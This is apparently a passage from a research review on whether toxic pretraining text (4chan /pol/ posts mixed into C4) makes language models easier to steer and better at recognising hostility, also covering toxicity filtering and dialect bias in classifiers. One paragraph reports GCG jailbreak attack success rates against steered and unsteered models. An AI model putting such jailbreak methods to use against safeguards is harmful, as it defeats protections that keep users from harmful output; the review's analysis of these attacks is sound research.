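They first tested the idea on artificial sequences produced by three Markov chains, which are rules that set the probability of each next symbol given the current one. The chains used the same four symbols with different probabilities, which gave a model 12 features to represent. They then trained tiny transformers (the kind of network used in language models) with only four dimensions for those features. By the formula above, the largest entanglement had to be at least 0.43.

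One chain supplied less training data than the others. The researchers varied its share and trained ten models on each mixture. When the chain was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

This suggests that rarity makes a concept unusually entangled and that more data reduces the entanglement to a normal level. It doesn't show that extra data can make a concept less entangled than its neighbours. It is also hard to know how far the result applies to a real language model, since nobody knows how many concepts one represents.

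Two other studies make the mechanism more plausible. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as which city is the capital of France in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They could estimate how often a term appeared in a model's pretraining data from how linearly the model represented such facts, meaning how well simple directions could capture them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked better on those a model represented more linearly, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Frequent concepts may therefore be easier to steer, but neither study varied the amount of toxic text.

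### Mixing 4chan into C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from the /pol/ collection. The 4chan share was 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%, and they trained two models with different random seeds at each level. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total rose from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion.

Li and colleagues describe 4chan as almost completely toxic. But if 37% of its posts were toxic, the rate found on /pol/, then toxic posts made up only about 4% of the training mixture that was 10% 4chan data. Raw Common Crawl has a similar share of toxic pages, though hate is much rarer in it.

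The researchers tested the models on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built, contains unfinished sentences chosen because they tend to elicit toxic continuations. Perspective scored the models' continuations, and the results below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

To check for side effects, they measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, which shows how badly the model predicts that text. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to a perplexity of about 13.

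Their main treatment was a form of steering called inference-time intervention. It acts on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another in a transformer. The researchers trained a probe, a linear classifier, on each head's activations to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. They then selected the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their activations away from toxicity as the model wrote, testing three strengths. They also tried an instruction to be respectful, SFT, and DPO. The table compares the clean models with those trained on 10% 4chan.

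| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
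| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan models were clearly more toxic than the clean models, but after every treatment they were less toxic than clean models given the same treatment.

The instruction had almost no effect on the clean models' RealToxicityPrompts score, but it nearly halved the 4chan models' score. One possible reason is that the 4chan models had learned to associate toxicity with text that looks like /pol/, and an instruction about inclusivity and ethical guidelines looks nothing like it. The clean models had no such obvious cue, because the toxic text left in C4 is scattered among ordinary pages. This would resemble the experiment by Clarke and colleagues in which clean examples taught a model to use an old-fashioned voice with only one user.

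SFT removed all of the extra toxicity that the 4chan posts had caused, at least on these two tests. This is direct evidence on whether post-training can undo the effects of hostile pretraining text, and the text came from a real forum, whereas Tice and colleagues used stories about AI. After SFT, the 4chan models were also about two points less toxic than the clean ones, but a gap that small could be chance with only two models per mixture.

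The gap was much larger after DPO, at 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the loss was nearly the same. DPO barely changed the clean models' scores. This is probably the most useful result for developers of assistants, who rely heavily on this kind of post-training. The preference data was UltraFeedback, a general-purpose set not designed to reduce toxicity.

Adding more 4chan data helped only up to a point. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data, then rose, although it stayed below the clean models' level. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and the RealToxicityPrompts score at 10%, and both were higher at 20%. Li and colleagues don't explain why larger shares helped less. The benefit of a clearer representation may level off while the model's tendency to write toxic text keeps growing. They warn that 10% suits their small models and that other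 developers would need to experiment to find their own figure.

### Did toxicity become less entangled?

Li and colleagues conclude that training on 4chan data made toxicity less entangled with other concepts, but they measured entanglement only in the toy models. For OLMo-1B, they relied mainly on probe accuracy. They used 8,960 ToxiGen texts to compare a clean model with one whose training data included 25% 4chan. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the 4chan model, but that model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which are the heads that steering uses.

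Probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement, because a probe could separate toxic from harmless text perfectly along a direction that also affects the model's grammar. The 25% mixture was also past the turning point, so probe accuracy can't fully explain how easily the models were steered.

The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. About 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which are ordinary names for people whom /pol/ users often attack. The clean model's list includes "Gay". These directions may partly represent the targets of abuse. If so, steering away from them could make a model reluctant to mention those groups. Li and colleagues did not test for this.

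Side effects are a more direct check, because suppressing a less entangled concept should damage the rest of the model less. Weak steering fits this prediction well. It raised the loss by 0.03 in both kinds of model, but lowered the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the 4chan models and only 5 in the clean ones.

Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan models and 0.28 in the clean ones, which doesn't fit the theory of reduced entanglement. This doesn't refute the theory, because inference-time intervention normally scales each push by how much activations vary along the direction. If toxic and harmless text differ more in the 4chan models, the same setting would push them harder. But the result means the evidence for reduced entanglement in OLMo-1B is still indirect.

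### How strong is the evidence?

The most striking result, a ToxiGen score of 2.6, came from strong steering, which also raised the model's loss to 3.23. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, almost twice that of the unsteered model. The steered model is noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and some of its apparent civility may come from writing less coherently.

A fairer comparison is between treatments that did similar damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan models (loss 2.85) and strong steering of the clean ones (loss 2.88). The 4chan models still did much better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.3 against 13.3. They did have an advantage on RealToxicityPrompts with weaker steering. Weak steering brought them to 20.1 with a loss of 2.65, while it took medium steering to bring the clean models to 20.4, with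 a loss of 2.72.

The steering gain may have been larger on ToxiGen because steering worked best against the kind of hate the models had seen most. ToxiGen is about demographic groups, which /pol/ users attack constantly. The researchers also trained their probes on ToxiGen texts, which may have added to the gain. Neither factor can explain the DPO results, where the gain was larger on RealToxicityPrompts.

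It is also unclear how much steering matters in practice. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison called AxBench, in which steering vectors performed poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. The prompting and DPO results are therefore more important than the space Li and colleagues give them suggests.

The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, about 2 billion extra tokens in the 10% mixture. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens, they tested them only on MMLU, the test of exam questions, where accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%. They did not repeat the toxicity tests on these models, though the check would have been worthwhile. Extra training alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the 4chan models were no better than the clean ones at predicting web text.

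Those MMLU scores also show how limited the models were, since random guessing gets 25%. A larger model has more dimensions, so it might represent toxicity clearly even after training on a heavily filtered corpus. Its training data would probably also contain more toxic text in total, because larger models usually train on much more data and no filter is perfect. The benefit of adding 4chan data could therefore shrink as models get larger, though nobody seems to have tested this.

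Li and colleagues also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. They used GCG, an automated method that searches for text to add to a request, on 200 requests from AdvBench. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. That gap of 15 requests could easily have arisen by chance. The steered 4chan model was also the one with badly damaged fluency, which may have stopped it from giving usable harmful answers.

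The experiment is also limited because its outcome measure, Perspective, often misses contempt and bad faith. A steered model could replace its slurs with polite sneers and still score better. The experiment therefore supports a claim about openly toxic language, and extending that claim to other kinds of hostility is only a guess.

### Hostility or variety?

Posts on /pol/ differ from C4 pages in many ways besides hostility. They are short, informal and full of slang, and they come from conversations. Li and colleagues suggest that the variety these posts add may explain why a moderate amount of 4chan slightly improved MMLU scores. It could also explain some of the improvement in control, for example by helping the models distinguish forum writing from other writing.

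The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a model trained with an equal quantity of civil forum posts. A version of /pol/ without its toxic posts would be another useful comparison. If either worked as well as the full collection, developers could get the benefit without the abusive posts. Otherwise, the case that hostility itself matters would be much stronger.

Variety within the hostile text may matter too. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) compared training data for models that rewrite toxic text politely. Models trained on toxic examples written by language models did worse than one trained on human examples, apparently because the machine-written examples were repetitive. The human data contained 390 different insults, while Qwen3 32B used one swearword more than 15,000 times. This result is only suggestive because it comes from fine-tuning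 for a narrow task, but it gives some reason to doubt that a developer could replace real forum posts with a short list of slurs or many similar insults.

Threads in which people actually argue would be a better stand-in than /pol/. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a dataset of this kind, with 24,000 replies from Change My View, a subreddit where users post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on replies that were both persuasive and toxic, to test whether telling the model to write a mean reply during training would make it less mean when nobody asked for one. This method is also meant to keep the model able to write hostile replies without making hostility the default. But the experiment adds the replies in fine-tuning, so it can't show whether such text is useful in pretraining.

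### Related tests in larger models

No one appears to have published an attempt to replicate the 4chan experiment directly. Several later studies test related claims in larger models or with far more data, but most use harmful instructions or dangerous knowledge rather than hostility.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest support. The researchers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models. After safety training, all of the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Fine-tuning them on school maths problems then weakened the refusals. The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for one pretrained only on text that scored 0. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

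As with 4chan, this comparison changes more than one thing, because keeping only the safest text also removes many subjects. The same study suggests that models may not need harmful text in its original form. When moderately harmful pages were rewritten to explain the risks and added to the training data, compliance fell to 33.6%, lower than with the unfiltered text. Rewriting may be less useful for teaching a model about contempt, since it would usually remove the tone the model needs to recognise.

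Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained similar models on 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe. They say this complements the findings of Li and Maini. But their other models saw rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, which the safe-only model did not. The result shows that explicit teaching about harm is useful, but not that raw hostile text is.

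Their results partly support the proposed mechanism. The earlier they introduced the material about harm, the better a linear probe could separate safe from unsafe text. Early introduction also gave the best results when they used a method that steers the model away from unsafe continuations as it writes. Under ordinary sampling, however, the safest base models were those first trained on the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. A clear internal distinction may therefore make a model easier to control without making it behave better by default. The same happened in the 4chan experiment, where the untreated models were worse.

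The timing of the harmful text may also matter. Stories about misbehaving AI improved the final model when they appeared throughout pretraining, and Tice and colleagues cite the 4chan study as a possible explanation. The same pattern held on test questions for which the researchers had written no matching stories. On those questions, with no instructions about how to behave, the model trained on the stories throughout chose the harmful action 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the model trained on ordinary web text and 38% or 39% for models trained on the stories only near the end.

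If hostile text works the same way, adding 4chan posts to a finished base model, as Kilcher did, would be the wrong way to get the benefit. The parallel is uncertain, though. The model that saw the stories throughout began to behave better early in midtraining, before any post-training, although the proportion of such stories had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

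### Where the idea seems to fail

Removing dangerous knowledge seems to work much better than the 4chan result might suggest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to restore the knowledge.

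O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. Few documents contain the details of a laboratory method, so a model that never sees those details can't easily reconstruct them. Being rude or complying with a bad request requires no specialised facts, so filtering can't stop a model from knowing how to be rude, and might leave it understanding rudeness less well. They offer this as speculation, but they also tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues and found they were not consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

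In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found one case where filtering made models easier to control later. Using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, they removed individual medical tokens from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

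They argue that this doesn't contradict the research on toxicity. A model trained without medical terms can identify a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Toxic text often uses familiar words in a hostile way, so the model can't rely on novelty to identify it. Novelty was of limited use even to their own models, which could tell medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The argument applies even more strongly to contempt. Every word in "How lovely that you read the leaflet" appears constantly in friendly text, so no filter could make those words unfamiliar.

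*IF-GUIDE* (2025) poses a more direct challenge. Its method estimates which training data contributes to toxic output and suppresses what the model learns from that data. The researchers report much lower toxicity and greater robustness, which they attribute to preventing the model from forming toxic representations. Li and colleagues would expect a model without a good representation of toxicity to be harder to control. Both approaches may work, since a model that rarely produces toxic text needs less control, but nobody has compared them on the same model and tests.

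### How other researchers use the result

Later papers sometimes cite the 4chan study for more than it found. Sam and colleagues cite it as evidence that removing harmful content can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. But in the study's jailbreak test, the clean model was no more compliant than the 4chan model without steering, and the gap after steering was small enough to be due to chance. The study's main evidence is about toxic language. Tice and colleagues cite it, along with the work by Maini and colleagues, as showing that toxic pretraining data leads to safer models. They leave out the condition that someone must first steer, instruct or fine-tune those models.

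Broader reviews are more cautious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs, describes evidence that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes reduces it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that engineering the pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful capabilities and propensities. Engineering the data can mean adding, rewriting or removing text, so this claim doesn't settle whether a developer should keep hostile threads.

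## Does removing hostile text weaken a model's ability to recognise hostility?

Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to training data to test whether this made models easier to keep civil. A simpler reason to keep some hostile text is that a model may need to have read abuse to recognise it. An assistant that mistakes a sneer for a compliment can't help the person who received it. Experiments with small models suggest that strict toxicity filters weaken recognition, while mild ones barely affect it. Most of this evidence comes from web pages that Perspective scored as toxic and from tests about hate against social groups, so it is a weak guide to how filtering affects recognition of contempt and bad faith.

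### Why the two abilities develop together

Suppose a training document contains the sneer "How lovely that you read the leaflet", followed by the reply "There's no need to be rude." If *c* is the earlier part of the thread, the model's loss on these two posts is

−log P(sneer | *c*) − log P(reply | *c*, sneer)

Training on the thread lowers the loss on both the sneer and the reply. Making the sneer more probable teaches the model to write sneers. Making the reply more probable after a sneer than after a sincere compliment requires the model to recognise that the sneer was rude. Filtering out the thread removes both lessons. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* describes ordinary next-token training as entangling the ability to understand such text with the ability to generate it.

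Recognising hostility can also contribute directly to producing it. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao et al., 2022) notes that people on the internet very often answer one toxic remark with another, and that dialogue models trained on their conversations tend to do the same. To copy this habit, a model has to detect that the first remark was toxic.

Researchers measure a model's tendency to produce hostile text separately from its ability to recognise it. To measure production, they give the model prompts and score its continuations, usually with Perspective. To measure recognition, they test whether the model can classify texts that already have labels. The texts in ToxiGen are machine-written, while Social Bias Frames contains posts labelled for offensiveness. The examples in DynaHate are harder because people wrote them over several rounds to fool a classifier. Some researchers fine-tune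 the model on labelled examples before testing it, while others only train a probe on its activations or ask it to classify the text. Fine-tuning is the most lenient test because the model can learn from the labelled examples what it missed in pretraining.

### Filtering C4 and the Pile

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large controlled test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, code and research papers. They used C4 without its usual word-list filter. They removed documents with Perspective scores above a cut-off, which ranged from 0.95 (the mildest filter) to 0.3 (the strictest). For one model, they instead removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

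The researchers fine-tuned each model on the recognition sets before testing it. They measured toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts and with prompts about gender, race and religion. They measured general ability with more than two dozen question sets. The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Removed from C4 | Data kept | Recognition | Toxic output | Question answering |
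|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Nothing | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −1.8 | −25.6 | – |

Filtering at 0.5 reduced toxic output by about a third and recognition by less than 2%, which many developers would consider a good trade-off. The strictest filter was a worse trade-off because it nearly tripled the loss of recognition. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 on one round and from 84.2 to 75.6 on another. The ToxiGen score fell by only 0.9 points. Fine-tuning may be enough to teach a model the patterns in ToxiGen's machine-written statements, but not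 the tricks people use to avoid detection.

The word list had roughly the same effect as the 0.7 cut-off but removed more of C4 (21% rather than 14%). On the Pile, the strictest Perspective filter reduced recognition by 2.7% and toxic output by 31.1%.

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each filter, so the smaller differences are uncertain. They also reported two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames. Still, recognition fell with every step towards stricter filtering on both corpora, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

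"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" recommends removing the least toxic text when recognition is the priority. The evidence comes from a single model. By the paper's figures, the removal would have raised the share of its training text scoring above 0.5 for toxicity from about 24% to 26%. It is surprising that such a small change raised toxic output by 15.6%, and the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

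That 24% is also far above the 2–5% that auditors found in web corpora. Part of the difference may come from the missing word list, and part from document length, since highly toxic C4 documents were 2.5 times as long as average. A filter that removes a quarter of the corpus must remove a lot of text that is clearly not a hostile thread.

### Why quality filters acted differently

A strict toxicity filter also reduces the amount of training data, which Longpre and colleagues suggest may explain the drop in question answering. The smaller dataset is less likely to explain the drop in toxicity recognition, because filtering C4 for quality instead improved recognition even when it removed more than half of the corpus.

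The quality filter, a classifier Google had used for its PaLM model, favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

| Removed from C4 | Data kept | Recognition | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality 9% | 91% | −0.1 | +7.3 | +2.5 |
| Lowest-quality 16% | 84% | +1.1 | +10.4 | +1.0 |
| Lowest-quality 27% | 73% | +1.2 | +11.1 | +1.2 |
| Lowest-quality 54% | 46% | +1.8 | +9.6 | +0.7 |
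| Highest-quality 27% | 73% | −0.9 | +9.7 | −3.1 |

Highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than mild ones, so filtering for quality does not necessarily make a model more civil. Books had the most profane and sexual content of any source in the Pile, but their sentences were also well edited. A quality filter therefore removes spam and garbled pages but keeps a novel in which the characters abuse each other.

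This doesn't explain the last row, where removing the best text also raised toxic output. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't account for the behaviour. Chance may explain some of the increase. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, the model trained on unfiltered C4 had a toxicity rate of 3.4% in this comparison and 3.9% in the earlier one. With the higher baseline, the increases of 7% to 11% shrink to about 3% to 6%.

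The researchers also removed one type of source at a time from the Pile. Without books, recognition fell by 1.3% and toxic output by 6.2%. Without pages that Reddit users had linked to, they fell by 1.5% and 5.2%. Removing the conversational sources changed almost nothing, but this is weak evidence about the effect of removing quarrels, because those sources supplied only about 1% of the data and consisted of things like subtitles, office emails, technical support chats and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

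### Do forum text, post-training or scale make a difference?

In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) used the closest stand-in for hostile threads, comments from Reddit communities banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They continued training BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on these comments. The retrained model outperformed ordinary BERT on every abuse-detection dataset they tried. Since BERT had learned from Wikipedia and books, part of the improvement could have come from familiarity with Reddit rather than with abuse.

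Later work makes that explanation less likely. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* reports that after continual pretraining of OLMo 1B on text that was about 5% toxic Reddit documents, a probe trained on the model's activations became better at identifying toxic comments. Training on only the civil sentences of those documents brought no improvement. In a shorter experiment, recognition kept improving as the researchers increased the toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. Li and colleagues likewise found that detection on ToxiGen improved steadily with the share of 4chan data.

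Post-training improves recognition but doesn't clearly close the gap. In the experiment with toxic Reddit documents, SFT on 150,000 general examples improved recognition in all of the models. But the best combination of recognition and civility still came from two models whose training data included toxic comments, under a method meant to stop them from learning to write any. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labelled examples of the task itself, which should have helped more, but the strictly filtered models still lagged. In the 2024 version of their paper, they acknowledge that they tested only fine-tuned models. Filtering might do more harm to a model that is given only an instruction, because it has no labelled examples to learn from.

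An earlier experiment suggests that a modest increase in size doesn't compensate for missing text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 after removing everything that scored above 0.05, a much stricter cut-off than any Longpre and colleagues used. A toxicity classifier built on the model's internal representations lost 0.05 of its F1 score, which fell to 0.73. The model also became much worse at predicting toxic text:

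| Model | Training data | Loss on least toxic pages | Loss on most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | Unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | Filtered at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters | Unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 |

On the most toxic pages, filtering raised the larger model's perplexity from about 14 to 34. The unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters reached about 18. Filtering weakened the ability to recognise toxic text much less than the ability to predict it.

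Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for models as large as current commercial ones. Those models understand ordinary English insults well, as the results below show, so any remaining gap is probably in recognising less obvious hostility.

### Sarcasm, coded insults and bad faith

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises several studies of implicit hate. In one, GPT-4o often misread hate expressed through metaphor. In another, older models did about 20–30% better when researchers told them whom a text was about. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper reporting the opposite mistake, that language models are excessively sensitive to implicit hate. Models could make both mistakes if they rely too much on the topic, flagging a harmless remark because it mentions a minority and missing a hateful metaphor because it doesn't.

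Newer benchmarks test indirect hostility more specifically. *SarcasTraps* (2026) compares how well models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, detect sarcastic and plain hate speech in Turkish. Separate scores are useful because a good overall score can hide a failure on sarcasm. However, the benchmark's prompt defines hate speech as an attack on people's identity, so sarcasm about someone's intelligence or skills wouldn't count. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) covers indirect and playful comments in Chinese.

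Soft-HateBench, a 2026 benchmark cited in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), may be the closest available test of bad-faith argument. It tests moderation models on hostility that is presented as reasoning and complies with a platform's rules. But people can sincerely believe hateful arguments, and they can argue in bad faith without hating anyone. Comparing finished models on a benchmark also can't show whether filtering the pretraining data caused a failure, because the models differ in many other ways.

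Another reason bad faith is difficult to recognise is that a detector needs the earlier posts to identify a misrepresentation on a forum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a paper about small, fast decision models, describes a similar problem with some faults in AI replies. For example, nobody can tell that a model is flattering a user's mistaken belief without knowing what the user believes. In the tests the paper describes, changing which context the detector received mattered more than rewording the question.

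### Insults in Bangla

Languages with less text online offer a natural, though imperfect, comparison. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested five models from large developers, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on derogatory expressions in Bangla. They paired 53 of these with English expressions that serve the same purpose and asked each model to explain them.

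| Condition | Understood the Bangla insult | Repeated the Bangla insult |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| Latin letters | 83.8% | 95.5% |
| Extra spaces between characters | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.7% | 96.2% |

The models understood 97.0% of the English insults, a difference of 21 answers out of 265. They repeated the insult equally often in both languages. Habib and colleagues treat repetition as a safety failure and conclude that safety training depends on familiar wording rather than meaning. This measure is questionable because an explanation of an insult will usually contain it, so repetition doesn't show that the models would insult anyone.

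The comprehension results are more relevant to recognition. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between the languages from 7.9 percentage points to 3.8, so a model can work out some of what it doesn't immediately recognise. The models also misjudged severity, rating 100 expressions an average of 3.88 out of 5 for offensiveness, while native speakers gave them 2.99. One rating of mild slang was 4 points too high, though one of a threat was 2 points too low.

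One might expect this from models that had seen few Bangla arguments and so had little evidence of which words people shrug off. But they had presumably seen less Bangla of every kind, and Habib and colleagues didn't vary the training data. Comparing two models trained on equal amounts of Bangla, one with forum arguments and one without, would show whether hostile text in particular matters.

### Who bears the cost

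If a model gets worse at recognising hostility, moderators who use it as a classifier have more errors to deal with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum receives 100,000 comments a day and 3% are hostile. A model that correctly classifies 90% of hostile comments and 90% of civil ones misses 300 hostile comments and wrongly flags 9,700 civil ones. If both rates fall to 85%, it misses 450 and wrongly flags 14,550. That is 150 more missed comments, but moderators have 4,850 more false alarms to review, or users lose that many more civil comments if moderators remove flagged comments without reviewing them.

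Failing to recognise hostility can also harm people who use an assistant. Someone might paste in a message from a colleague and ask whether it is an insult or a joke. A model that misses the contempt could advise a friendly reply, and one that underestimates a threat could do more serious harm. A model can also misread its own user. It might take "Brilliant work, you've deleted my thesis" as a compliment and fail to address the lost thesis.

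One objection is that the assistant itself doesn't need to have read hostile text, because a separate classifier could detect hostility. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that small classifiers can check text for safety about as accurately as systems built on language models, and much faster. Such a classifier doesn't write replies, so a developer could train it on hostile threads without worrying that it will insult people.

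For moderation, this is a strong objection if the classifier is good, but classifiers can differ greatly in accuracy. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) found that Perspective was right about 61% of a set of labelled Reddit comments, while a fine-tuned version of BERT was right about 89%. BERT had the advantage of training on similar labels, which a moderator would have to pay people to produce. Giving a classifier written rules is cheaper but less reliable. In one evaluation described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, giving small classifiers an explicit definition of hate changed up to 28% of their decisions without consistently improving them.

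The objection is weaker for an assistant, which has to respond to the hostility once a classifier has found it. A toxicity score of 0.9 could prompt the assistant to be careful, but it wouldn't show which remark was the insult, what the insult implied, or whether the user had written or received it.

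## Whose speech do toxicity filters remove?

Toxicity filters also remove text that isn't hostile, and some groups lose far more of it than others. The best-documented case is African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. In "He be driving", for example, "be" means that he drives regularly. Most of the evidence comes from single tweets and whole web pages, so it shows how filters treat the dialect, but only indirectly how they treat forum arguments among its speakers.

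### How annotators' mistakes reach the filter

A toxicity classifier learns from texts people have labelled, so it also learns the labellers' mistakes. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for such mistakes in two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets, their locations and US census data on race. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

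The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false alarms. They use "White-aligned English" to mean the varieties associated with white Americans.

| Classifier's training data | False alarm | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection | "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifiers also missed a larger share of the white-aligned tweets they should have flagged. The one trained on the larger collection passed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as abuse, hate or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

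The 46.3% figure doesn't apply to AAE in general, because the smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. On a much larger set of tweets collected without such a search, both classifiers still rated AAE tweets as offensive or abusive about twice as often. Calling this bias assumes that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that assumption.

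The second experiment in "The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" compared crowdworkers' judgements of the same 1,351 tweets. Some crowdworkers were told each tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Without this information, crowdworkers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English (AAE) could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they were thinking about race. Three-quarters of the crowdworkers were white, and some may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the result suggests that many of the original labels came from people who didn't know how AAE speakers use certain words.

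Perspective API gave similar results. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though in African American English the second sentence means the same thing as the first and isn't rude.

Words for minorities cause false alarms for a slightly different reason. People often direct abuse at gay people or Muslims, so the words "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many comments that annotators correctly label toxic. A classifier can then learn to treat the words as signs of toxicity. To fix this, the classifier's training data would need more harmless comments that mention the same groups. Better annotators wouldn't help, because the labels were already right.

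### Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults

The hardest cases are reclaimed slurs, such as "queer", which members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes how LGBTQ+ people use such terms in "mock impoliteness", feigned rudeness that expresses solidarity. The same sentence may be a greeting or abuse, depending on whether a friend or a stranger says it.

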